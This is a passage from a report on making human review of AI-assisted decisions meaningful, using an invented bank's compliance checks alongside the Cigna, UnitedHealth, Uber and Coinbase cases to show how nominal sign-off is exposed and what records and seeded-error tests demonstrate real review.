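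There is little evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) attributes this finding to earlier research, which appears to be the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but none of the three designs in that experiment asked people to consider why the advice might be wrong. A bank should treat the idea as plausible and test it.

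If each alert takes one minute, writing reasons for 3,000 alerts takes 50 hours a month. Reviewers under pressure will soon paste the same sentence into every file. The bank can make this harder by having them select the passage that most supports their decision and the one that weighs most against it, since these passages differ from file to file.

### Warning signals on doubtful cases

A bank could also have other AI models rate each recommendation and warn the analyst about the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system by the team behind the Pakistani trials. The paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it in June.

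Seventy-two doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases, adapted from real ones, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the trial's design was standard, with one group seeing the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- **An accuracy cue** told the doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests.
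- **A traffic light** showed how confident three AI models were, on average, in the recommendation for that case.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large. Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the cues fully made up for the planted errors.

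According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the models' average confidence was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The usual AI safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was rating its own advice.

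#### When the light is wrong

A green light on a wrong recommendation gives the analyst a second reason to accept it. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which wrong ratings misled even very experienced radiologists, and a wrong green light could well mislead an analyst too. A red light on a correct recommendation takes up the analyst's time and may lead her to overturn it.

In the example of the invented bank, 60 of the 3,000 alerts have wrong recommendations, and reviewers correct 27 of them without any lights. The bank now adds lights, which turn red for 42 of the 60. If reviewers correct 60% of those 42, they catch about 25. To match their earlier result, they also have to correct two of the 18 errors that got no warning, which seems achievable. But if the lights turn red for only 30 of the 60, reviewers correct 18 of those at the same rate and have to find nine of the other 30 unaided.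 They may well find fewer, because the lack of a warning suggests that these recommendations are safe.

False alarms add to the problem. If the lights also turn red for 10% of the 2,940 correct recommendations, there are 294 false warnings and 42 true ones. Seven out of eight red lights are then wrong, so reviewers have good reason to start ignoring them.

The raters are most likely to miss an error they would have made themselves. Ghanem cites research in which different AI models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. In another study, researchers combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. This is a reason to be cautious about the nudge trial, because the researchers planted its errors, and other models may recognise planted errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes on its own.

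Ghanem proposes a ratio that a bank can use to check this:

*ρ* = share of the AI's own errors that the checker misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses

If the lights miss 10% of planted errors but 40% of the AI's own, *ρ* is 4, and a test with planted errors alone would understate the miss rate on the AI's own errors by a factor of four. A ratio of 1 means the checker finds the AI's own errors as easily as planted ones. The bank should measure the ratio again whenever it changes either model.

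It would also be safer to drop the green light and show only specific warnings, such as "the summary does not mention the birth date on the sanctions list". The analyst can check such a warning in seconds, and she gets no general assurance that a file is fine.

A bank should also tell reviewers that the AI is "wrong in 5 of 100 similar files" instead of "95% accurate", using a figure from its own tests of that kind of file. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran experiments with a medical setting that compared telling people how accurate an AI was with telling them how often it was wrong. Emphasising the risk of error did more to protect people from the AI's bias.

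### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds most if she examines the file without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's advice. The AI Act requires this kind of separate check for some face matches, but a bank can use it for any decision where a mistake would do serious harm.

Even reviewers who work separately tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 55% of the AI's errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 30%, or 18 of the 60. But suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Each still misses 55% on average, but both miss 42.5%, or about 26 of the 60. The second reviewer then catches about seven of the errors the first one missed, rather than the 15 the bank might have expected.

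Choosing a second reviewer with different experience should help. If the first analyst specialises in sanctions, the second could be someone who understands the furniture trade and knows which invoices an importer would normally have.

Reviewing all 3,000 alerts twice would double the work, so the bank has to choose which ones get a second review. It's better to choose by the harm a mistake could do, for example by sending every proposed refusal to a second person, and to add a random sample of the rest. If the bank instead chose only the alerts where the first reviewer disagreed with the AI, reviewers would learn that they could avoid a colleague's scrutiny by agreeing with it.

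### How many reviewers does the bank need?

None of these designs works if the reviewer has no time to read the file. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for casework, after training, meetings and leave. Reviewing the 3,000 alerts then takes 1,000 hours, more than eight reviewers can provide. If the bank has only four reviewers, they have 480 hours in total, or 9.6 minutes per alert.

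The safeguards need time as well:

| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| First review of 3,000 alerts, 20 minutes each | 1,000 |
| Recording a first judgment and a reason, one minute each | 50 |
| Separate second review of 300 alerts, 20 minutes each | 100 |
| Reviewing 60 seeded errors, 20 minutes each | 20 |
| Total | 1,170 |

Seeded errors are known faults that the bank places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The total hours require ten reviewers at 120 hours each.

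A bank with only four reviewers can review 1,440 alerts carefully each month. To handle the other 1,560, it can hire more people or make the evidence quicker to check. Where the law allows software to close alerts, the bank can also send fewer to reviewers, but it will then miss more suspicious ones. If it does none of these, reviewers will halve their time per alert without anyone deciding they should.

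Ghanem argues that when people have to approve a large number of actions individually, they may catch fewer errors than they would by checking samples from an automated process with strict limits. This hypothesis is also untested, and a bank can't act on it where the law requires a person to decide each case. It is still a good argument against adding approvals that no law requires and nobody has time to do properly.

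#### Seven conditions for effective review

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human oversight, each with an indicator that shows whether an organisation meets it. The list draws on earlier research, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. This is how it might apply to the invented bank:

| Condition | What the bank arranges | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Regular practice on files without AI | Errors caught when working unaided |
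| Time | Enough minutes for a competent review | Typical review time and length of the queue |
| Information | Evidence, its sources and the AI's uncertainty on the screen | Missing items in past cases |
| Judgment before verdict | A recorded judgment before the advice appears | Share of cases with one, and how often it differs from the AI's advice |
| Vigilance | Seeded errors in the normal queue | Share caught over time, and overrides compared with the AI's error rate |
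| Organisational independence | Reviewers who don't report to the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | A tested way to stop the system | How long a stop takes in a drill |

Vigilance may be the hardest thing to maintain. Ghanem cites research in which experts stopped checking a system because it was reliably right, and started again when its reliability varied. Training did not prevent the lapse in checking. Seeded errors give reviewers something to find even in months when the system makes few mistakes. Rotating analysts between alerts, new applications and work without AI might help for the same reason, though this is an inference, not a finding.

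The review work also has to be bearable. In the marking workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants felt better about checking borderline answers, or areas where they knew the AI was weak, than about checking everything. They also wanted to compare notes with other reviewers. Some liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, so a bank shouldn't let reviewers pick their own files.

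#### Targets that reward the wrong thing

A target for alerts closed per hour rewards agreeing with the AI, since that is the fastest way to finish. A target for overrides is no better, because it can force a reviewer to reject correct recommendations. Suppose she reviews 3,000 alerts a month and the AI is wrong about 2% of them. A perfect reviewer would override only that 2%, so a 5% target would make her overturn another 90 recommendations that were correct.

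A zero override rate is still a warning sign. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. But the rate alone can't show whether the overrides are correct. The bank should judge reviewers by the seeded errors they catch and the correct recommendations they leave alone, and should keep their pay independent of how many customers they accept or refuse. It should also give them a month's results at a time, because one missed error is weak evidence of how well someone reviews.

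### New screens for Maria's application

The bank can combine these choices in a new sequence of screens that hides the AI's advice until the fifth screen. This only works if the analyst can't guess the advice from having received the file, so the same queue has to contain applications the AI would accept and ones it would refuse. EU law already requires a person to be involved in both kinds of decision.

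| Screen | What the analyst sees | What she can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The file | Maria's passport, company papers and answers, and a list of the checks that ran or failed | Start, report a failed check, or pass the file to someone with the right expertise |
| 2. The name match | The passport beside the full sanctions entry, without the match score | Same person, different person, or can't tell |
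| 3. The source of funds | The bank's written requirement beside everything Maria sent | Enough, not enough, or ask Maria |
| 4. First judgment | Her own answers so far | Accept, refuse, ask for more information, or refer to a senior colleague |
| 5. The AI's advice | The recommendation, its reasoning with links to sources, any specific warnings, and how often the AI is wrong on similar files | Open any source or return to the documents |
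| 6. Final decision | Her first judgment beside the AI's advice | The same four options as on screen 4 |

On screens 4 and 6, all four options look the same and none is preselected. The analyst selects the strongest evidence for her choice and the strongest against it, whether or not she agrees with the AI. If she changes her first judgment, she has to select the fact that changed it from a list that does not include "The AI recommends it".

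In Maria's case, the analyst sees on screen 2 that the person on the sanctions list is thirty years older, so she chooses "different person". On screen 3 she finds a bank statement that covers only two of the twelve months the bank asked about, and she chooses to ask for more information. Screen 5 then shows the AI's advice to refuse, which cites the name match and the missing statements. She keeps her decision because she has already ruled out the match and chosen to request the missing statements. The bank asks Maria for the other ten months.

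If Maria can't provide them or explain why, the analyst may still decide to refuse her. The file then goes to a second analyst, who starts at screen 1 and sees the AI's advice and the first analyst's decision only after recording her own judgment. If both refuse, the AI can start drafting the letter. If they disagree, a senior colleague reads the documents before seeing either analyst's reasons, and Maria's application stays open until that person decides.

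## How has nominal sign-off been exposed?

Maria gets the same refusal letter whether her analyst worked through all six screens or clicked past them. Nominal sign-off has therefore been exposed mainly when journalists, courts or regulators obtained evidence from inside a firm. A court has ruled against Uber on whether its staff really made the decisions, but similar claims against the insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth are still unproven.

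### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. A ProPublica investigation with the Capitol Forum, published in March 2023, found that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

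These denials went through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis":

1. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the codes with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, a medical director signs the denial.

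Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50 claims. According to internal documents, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours in total.

An average like this can understate review time if the software's clock misses some of the work, such as a doctor studying a list of claims before opening the approval screen. The number of denials gives an upper limit on the time per claim that doesn't depend on the clock. According to an internal spreadsheet, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds per claim. On the same schedule, two colleagues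 who denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months had at most 14 and 18 seconds per claim.

ProPublica's reporting also suggests why the reviews were so short. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small bill was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it went on to do. The company estimated in a presentation that adding the test would produce 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the plan saved money only if the doctors' reviews cost very little.

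#### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) answered the reporting in July of that year with a page of facts about PxDx, which it describes as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or artificial intelligence. Cigna says it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and its medical directors review those where the codes don't match. It says nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment, and that the treating doctor can appeal or resubmit the bill with a corrected code.

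The 94% figure and ProPublica's figures can both be true. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx in those two months, the total was about five million. But the automatic payments can't show how the doctors handled the other 6%.

In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI also doesn't matter here, because a fixed list of codes can replace a doctor's judgment as completely as a language model can.

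Cigna makes a stronger argument in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could work quickly because the policies already contained the medical evidence. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

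If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists a different one, there may be little left to consider. But a doctor who looks only at the codes is confirming that the software compared them correctly. She can't tell whether the patient needed the test, since the reason may be in his records.

That happened to van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer read his records and concluded that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. One successful appeal doesn't show how many other denials were wrong. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so for most patients the batch approval was probably the only time a Cigna doctor considered their claim.

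#### The lawsuit

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of it to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether it would give them a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim.

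The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The court rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. It held that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also held that the allegations, if true, would breach a California law that allows only licensed clinicians to deny care as unnecessary. It reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

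The court did dismiss all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not alleged enough to show that their plans entitled them to payment. But an insurer can be right to refuse payment and still have broken its promise that a doctor would decide. Similarly, Maria's bank could have good grounds to refuse her and still break the rule that a person must be involved.

Records can clear a firm as well as incriminate it. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost the right to challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had found none for these three. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx had not handled their claims.

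By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed for both sides, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the lawyers had begun questioning its staff. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

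### Targets at UnitedHealth

Timing data would not expose a reviewer who reads every file but knows which answer her employer wants. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool raises this problem.

The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need, for example in a rehabilitation centre, by comparing her with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their claims include breach of contract and insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law's health care litigation tracker (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

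UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide for staff and families, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. If so, the tool does pre-checking and a person makes the final decision. One way to test this claim is to look at how free staff were to depart from the prediction.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, cites internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. The documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

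If the tool predicts a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a target applied to each patient would leave staff no room to add even one day. If the target instead applied to the average across many patients, staff could give one patient an extra week, but they would need to shorten other stays to make up for it. Either version would give staff a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the tool.

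#### The "90% error rate"

The complaint alleges that roughly 90% of nH Predict denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Many accounts of the case treat the 90% figure as nH Predict's overall error rate, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

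A reversal rate this high is still a warning sign. It suggests that a second person reviewing these cases usually reaches a different conclusion, so the bank or insurer should ask what the first person did. New evidence may explain some of the reversals, because patients often send new documents with an appeal. To rule this out, a firm could give fresh reviewers a random sample of its denials with only the original evidence. If they reversed most of those too, the first reviews were probably poor.

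In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The ruling did not determine whether the company's staff decided the cases themselves.

### Uber's fraud reviews

The Uber case went further than the American ones because a court examined the firm's account of its human review and rejected it. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that specialists on its risk team then investigated, with at least two of them having to agree before an account was deactivated.

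A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and there was no evidence that they had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions and the reasoning behind them.

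The court reached this conclusion without a log of 1.2-second reviews. Uber's failure to provide the details counted against it because Uber knew who its reviewers were and what they had done, while the drivers had no way to find out. Requiring two people to agree does not help if nobody can say what either of them examined.

The ruling doesn't prove that the risk team never looked at a file. Its members may have investigated carefully but left too little evidence of it, in which case the legal result for the firm was the same as if they hadn't investigated.

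A bank could easily end up in Uber's position. Suppose Maria challenges the bank's refusal and it answers that two trained analysts approved the decision. If she then asks what they read, what training they had and why they disregarded her reply of 14 March, a general description of the bank's procedure won't answer her questions.

### When the regulator asks how people use the tool

The ICO asked employers how they used recruitment tools described as "decision support" and found, without needing a complaint about a particular decision, that the tools often lacked meaningful human involvement. Many employers had relied on human involvement to argue that software was not making the decisions.

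An employer could get this wrong in good faith. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50 applications. If the ICO had only watched her work, it might have concluded that the process was sound. Somebody could find the gap by tracing one of the other 450 applicants through the system and asking which person rejected them.

The ICO's findings don't establish that a particular employer broke the law, but they don't depend on a leak or a rejected applicant who can afford to sue.

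#### A related case in financial crime compliance

A January 2023 settlement over financial crime compliance shows how a regulator responds to superficial checks, though the case wasn't about AI. New York's financial regulator found that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had treated its checks on new customers as a box-ticking exercise. Coinbase had also fallen behind on monitoring, and by late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. It hired contractors to clear them, but the regulator found many errors in their work.

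Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. It said it had taken substantial measures to fix what it called historical shortcomings. The findings come from a settlement, so no court tested them.

The contractors' errors most closely resemble nominal sign-off. Every alert a contractor closes makes the backlog look smaller, whether or not the contractor understood the case. A bank that uses AI to clear its backlog would face the same problem and could close alerts much faster.

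### Which evidence counted?

Five kinds of evidence raised doubts about whether a person had made the decision. Each can have an innocent explanation, which an investigator should rule out before calling the sign-off nominal.

| Evidence | Where it appeared | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing data | Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim | The clock missed part of the work, or the cases needed very little judgment |
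| Batch approvals | A former Cigna doctor's account of 50 claims in ten seconds | The reviewer had examined each case before approving them together |
| Missing reasons | The vague wording of van Terheyden's letter, which first made him suspicious | The reviewer had good reasons, but the letter used a standard text |
| Lack of authority or expertise | Uber's failure to explain what its reviewers were qualified to judge | The reviewers were qualified, but the firm didn't document it |
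| Targets for agreement | UnitedHealth's reported 1% target | Managers tracked the figure but let staff depart from it freely |

Evidence of nominal sign-off is most convincing when several kinds support the same conclusion. A short average review time might only mean that the cases were easy. That explanation is much less likely if the reviewer also approves cases in batches, sees no patient records and receives a monthly scorecard of how many cases she has cleared, as ProPublica reported about Cigna.

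The volume of decisions is the evidence that needs the least interpretation. A bank can repeat the Cigna calculation on its own staff by dividing each analyst's casework hours by the number of decisions in her name. An analyst who has 120 hours for casework in a month and signs 7,200 decisions has an average of one minute for each. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, even a well-trained analyst can't have carefully reviewed more than 5% of them.

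## What records show that a person decided?

Dividing an analyst's hours by her decisions can prove that she had too little time to judge every case. It can't prove the opposite, since an analyst with 20 minutes per file may spend most of them on something else. To show that a person decided Maria's application, the bank needs evidence at three levels:

- **the decision record**, which is the stored account of what the reviewer saw, did and concluded in one case;
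- **patterns across many decisions**, such as how often reviewers override the AI;
- **tests of the reviewers**, in which the bank knows the right answer and checks whether they find it.

Any one of these kinds of evidence can mislead on its own. A reviewer who opens every document without reading any still leaves a record of having opened them all. The pattern of her decisions may show that she isn't reading, but an odd pattern can also have an innocent cause. A test measures whether reviewers catch errors, but its results don't show why the bank refused Maria.

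### What a name and a time prove

Suppose the bank's log has one line on Maria: "J. Keller, 13 April, 10:16, refused." This proves that somebody using Keller's account clicked "refuse" at 10:16. That person could have been a colleague who borrowed her login, and even if it was Keller, the line doesn't show what she read.

Auditors of company accounts faced this problem long before AI. Managers often review monthly figures and sign them, and auditors have to work out whether such a review would catch a mistake. According to *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, confirming that somebody signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Finding no mistakes in the accounts isn't enough to show that it works either, so auditors have to test the review directly.

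The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the audit profession, says such a test usually examines the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions she reached. Asking managers about the review is not enough.

This guidance is about company accounts, but the reasoning also applies to Maria's bank. A low number of complaints about refusals doesn't show that analysts judged those cases well, because most customers can't see the file. If a manager says "our analysts read everything," the auditor still has to check.

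### The decision record, field by field

The table compares a weak record of Maria's refusal with a full one. In this version of the story, the bank asked her twice for the ten missing bank statements and she didn't send them.

| Field | Weak record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and authority | J. Keller | J. Keller, onboarding analyst, trained on the screening tool in January, authorised to refuse business accounts |
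| Model and policy versions | None | Risk model 4.2, summary instructions 17, due diligence policy of 1 February |
| What the screen showed | "Case summary" | Stored copies of all six screens, including the AI's advice to refuse |
| Evidence opened | None | Passport, full sanctions entry, two bank statements, both requests to Maria, her reply of 14 March |
| Judgement before the advice | None | "Refuse", locked at 10:11; the AI's advice appeared at 10:12 |
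| Final decision | Refused | Refuse the application |
| Reasons | "High risk, insufficient documents" | For: ten of twelve statements missing after two requests. Against: the two statements received show ordinary payments from furniture shops. Name match ruled out: the listed person is thirty years older |
| Edits | None | In the letter, Keller replaced "did not receive a reply" with "received statements for two of the twelve months" |
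| Times | 10:16 | File opened 09:52, decision signed 10:16, active for 21 minutes; letter approved 15:30 |
| Later changes | None | 22 April: Maria sends the missing statements. Keller reopens the case; the refusal of 13 April stays in the record |

The second analyst who judged the file without seeing Keller's decision has a separate record in the same format.

The bank should record what training and authority Keller had on the day she decided, because her job may change before anybody asks. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it hadn't explained what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

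The versions and screens let the bank reconstruct the case later. The JFSC calls this auditability, the ability to show afterwards how an AI-assisted outcome came about. The record may include the inputs, the system version, the output and any human review or override. The JFSC distinguishes auditability from explainability, which concerns why the system reached its result, so the bank can reconstruct what Keller saw even if nobody can explain every calculation inside the risk model.

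The bank needs copies of the screens Keller saw. If it asks a language model to summarise Maria's file again a year later, the new summary may differ from the original, even with the same model and instructions.

A copy of the final screen may still not show where a mistake began. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) compared standards for AI and regulated software that apply to drug development. Many of the standards mention audit trails, but few define how to reconstruct the steps an AI agent took between its instructions and its output. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment figures, but the ranking is misleading because the hand-off between them omits the hospitals' current capacity. Similarly, the bank's screening tool might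 find the birth date on the sanctions entry, but the summary tool might never receive it. To trace that fault, the bank has to store what each component passed to the next.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in surveys. An AI interviewer can reword questions and choose follow-ups, so a researcher who signs off the results without seeing what it asked can't judge the answers. If a chatbot collects Maria's documents, the record should contain its exact questions, because it may have asked only for "a recent statement", which her two months of statements would satisfy.

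Keller's first judgement counts as evidence only if the system locks it before loading the AI's advice. If she can fill in the field afterwards, she can copy the advice into it. Her reasons should cite facts that others can look up, since "high risk" would fit thousands of files. Later changes should appear as new entries, because overwriting the original record hides what the bank knew when it refused Maria.

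The full record contains about a dozen claims that an auditor can check, while the weak record contains three. Even the full record doesn't prove that Keller thought about the case, because she could have opened each document without reading it.

### Comparing overrides with errors

Suppose the AI in the invented bank makes 3,000 recommendations in a month and reviewers override 30 of them. That 1% override rate might mean that the AI is nearly always right, or that reviewers hardly check its recommendations. To find out which, the bank has to know how often the AI is wrong.

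Blind re-review can provide this figure. The bank draws a random sample of the recommendations and gives experienced investigators the original files, without the AI's advice or the first reviewer's decision. Two investigators judge each file separately, and a third settles any disagreement. Suppose they find that the AI was wrong in 4% of the sample, twice the rate in the earlier examples. This implies that about 120 of the 3,000 recommendations were wrong. The investigators also re-examine all 30 overrides, mixed in with other files, and agree with 24 of them.

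| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 2,874 | 96 | 2,970 |
| Reviewer overrode | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 2,880 | 120 | 3,000 |

The reviewers caught 24 of the 120 errors, or 20%, but they also overturned six correct recommendations. Their review therefore reduced the number of wrong outcomes from 120 to 102, and the error rate from 4% to 3.4%.

A bank can get a quick upper limit from the two rates alone, because reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides:

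share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate = 1% / 4% = 25%

But an override rate that equals the error rate doesn't prove that reviewers are finding the errors. If they had overridden 120 recommendations and only 24 of those had been wrong, they would have missed 96 errors and replaced 96 correct recommendations with wrong ones. The bank would have had 192 wrong cases, compared with 120 if it had followed the AI.

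The 20% is also a rough estimate. If the investigators re-examined 300 recommendations and found 12 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2.3% and 6.9%. That is 69 to 206 errors in the month, so the reviewers may have caught between 12% and 35% of them. The investigators make mistakes too. If the two of them disagree on 10% of the files, some of the AI's "errors" are probably cases on which competent people differ.

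#### What the first judgements add

Reviewers with a low catch rate may have noticed the errors but deferred to the AI. Their locked first judgements can show whether they did.

Suppose the reviewers' first judgements differed from the AI's advice in 240 cases. They kept their own judgement in 30 of these (the overrides) and switched to the AI's advice in the other 210. A blind re-review of all 240 cases finds that the first judgement was right in 80 and wrong in 160. In the 210 cases where the reviewers switched, their first judgement was right in 56 and wrong in 154.

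Reviewers were usually right to defer to the AI. Without it, they would have got 200 cases wrong: those 160, plus 40 in which they made the same mistake as the AI. With its advice, they got 102 wrong. But in more than half of the 96 errors that got through, a reviewer had initially judged the case correctly. More practice at spotting errors wouldn't help much with those, so the bank should read the reasons reviewers gave for changing their minds to find out what persuaded them.

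### Other patterns, and how they mislead

**Review time.** A very short review is hard to defend if the evidence takes longer to read. If Keller opens a 40-page bank statement for nine seconds, she hasn't read it. A long review proves much less, because she may have left the file open during lunch. The recorded time can also leave out work she does outside the system, such as telephoning Maria. The bank should compare the time with the length and difficulty of each file. It should also look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, because ten reviews of 20 minutes and ten of four seconds average about ten minutes. Once staff know that the bank measures time, some will leave files open longer than they need to.

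**Edit distance** is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the AI's draft into the final letter. Changing "10 March" to "14 March" is one edit but may correct the most important fact in the letter, while rewriting the greeting could take 40 edits and correct nothing. In Biro's experiment, some doctors edited faulty drafts and left the errors in. A bank can use edit distance to find letters that nobody changed, but it then has to check whether those letters contained errors.

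**Copied reasons.** If 400 records contain the same sentence, reviewers may have pasted it without thinking, or it may be correct each time because all 400 alerts were about the same employer's annual bonus. An auditor can tell which by checking whether the cited fact is in each file. Varied wording has become weaker evidence of thought, because a reviewer can ask a language model for 400 different sentences. The record should therefore show whether the reviewer typed the reason, pasted it or accepted a suggestion.

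**Differences between reviewers.** If the system assigns files at random, reviewers should receive a similar mix, and large differences between them need an explanation. But some differences arise by chance. Suppose ten equally careful reviewers each handle 300 files and override 1% on average. The probability that a particular reviewer overrides none is:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

In an ordinary month, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten reviewers never overrides the AI, so a manager who investigates every zero will often investigate a good reviewer. Close agreement among the reviewers isn't reassuring either, because they would also look consistent if they all followed the AI.

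### Seeded errors

Patterns depend on errors that the bank has to find first. If the bank plants the errors itself (seeding), it already knows the right answers. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that an organisation has to validate, instead of assuming that it reduces risk. Seeding is one way to validate it. There seems to be no published trial of seeded errors among AML reviewers, so a bank that uses them should treat its first months as a trial.

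The best material is the AI's own past mistakes, with names and other identifying details changed. The bank should include different kinds:

- wrong advice to refuse and wrong advice to accept;
- false statements in a summary;
- omissions, such as a missing birth date or a warning that never appeared;
- obvious errors and difficult ones.

It should also add test files in which the AI is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Ghanem proposes matched controls of this kind for testing checkers of software.

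Seeded files have to look like real ones, and that makes them dangerous. If Keller accepts a false recommendation to refuse, a real person must not get a refusal letter. The bank can prevent this in several ways:

1. It uses invented customers and never changes the advice on a real customer's live file.
2. A separate system holds the list of test cases and blocks every outside effect, such as letters, account changes and suspicious activity reports.
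3. Someone outside the review team tries to break the block before the first test.
4. Each test file has a contact address that the bank owns, in case the block fails.
5. A named person accounts for every test file at the end of the day.
6. The bank removes test files from its statistics and from the data it uses to train the AI.

The last step is easy to forget. At OCBC, cases that analysts confirm go back into the training data, so if an analyst confirmed an invented money mule, the model could be trained on a fictitious customer.

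#### How certain is the result?

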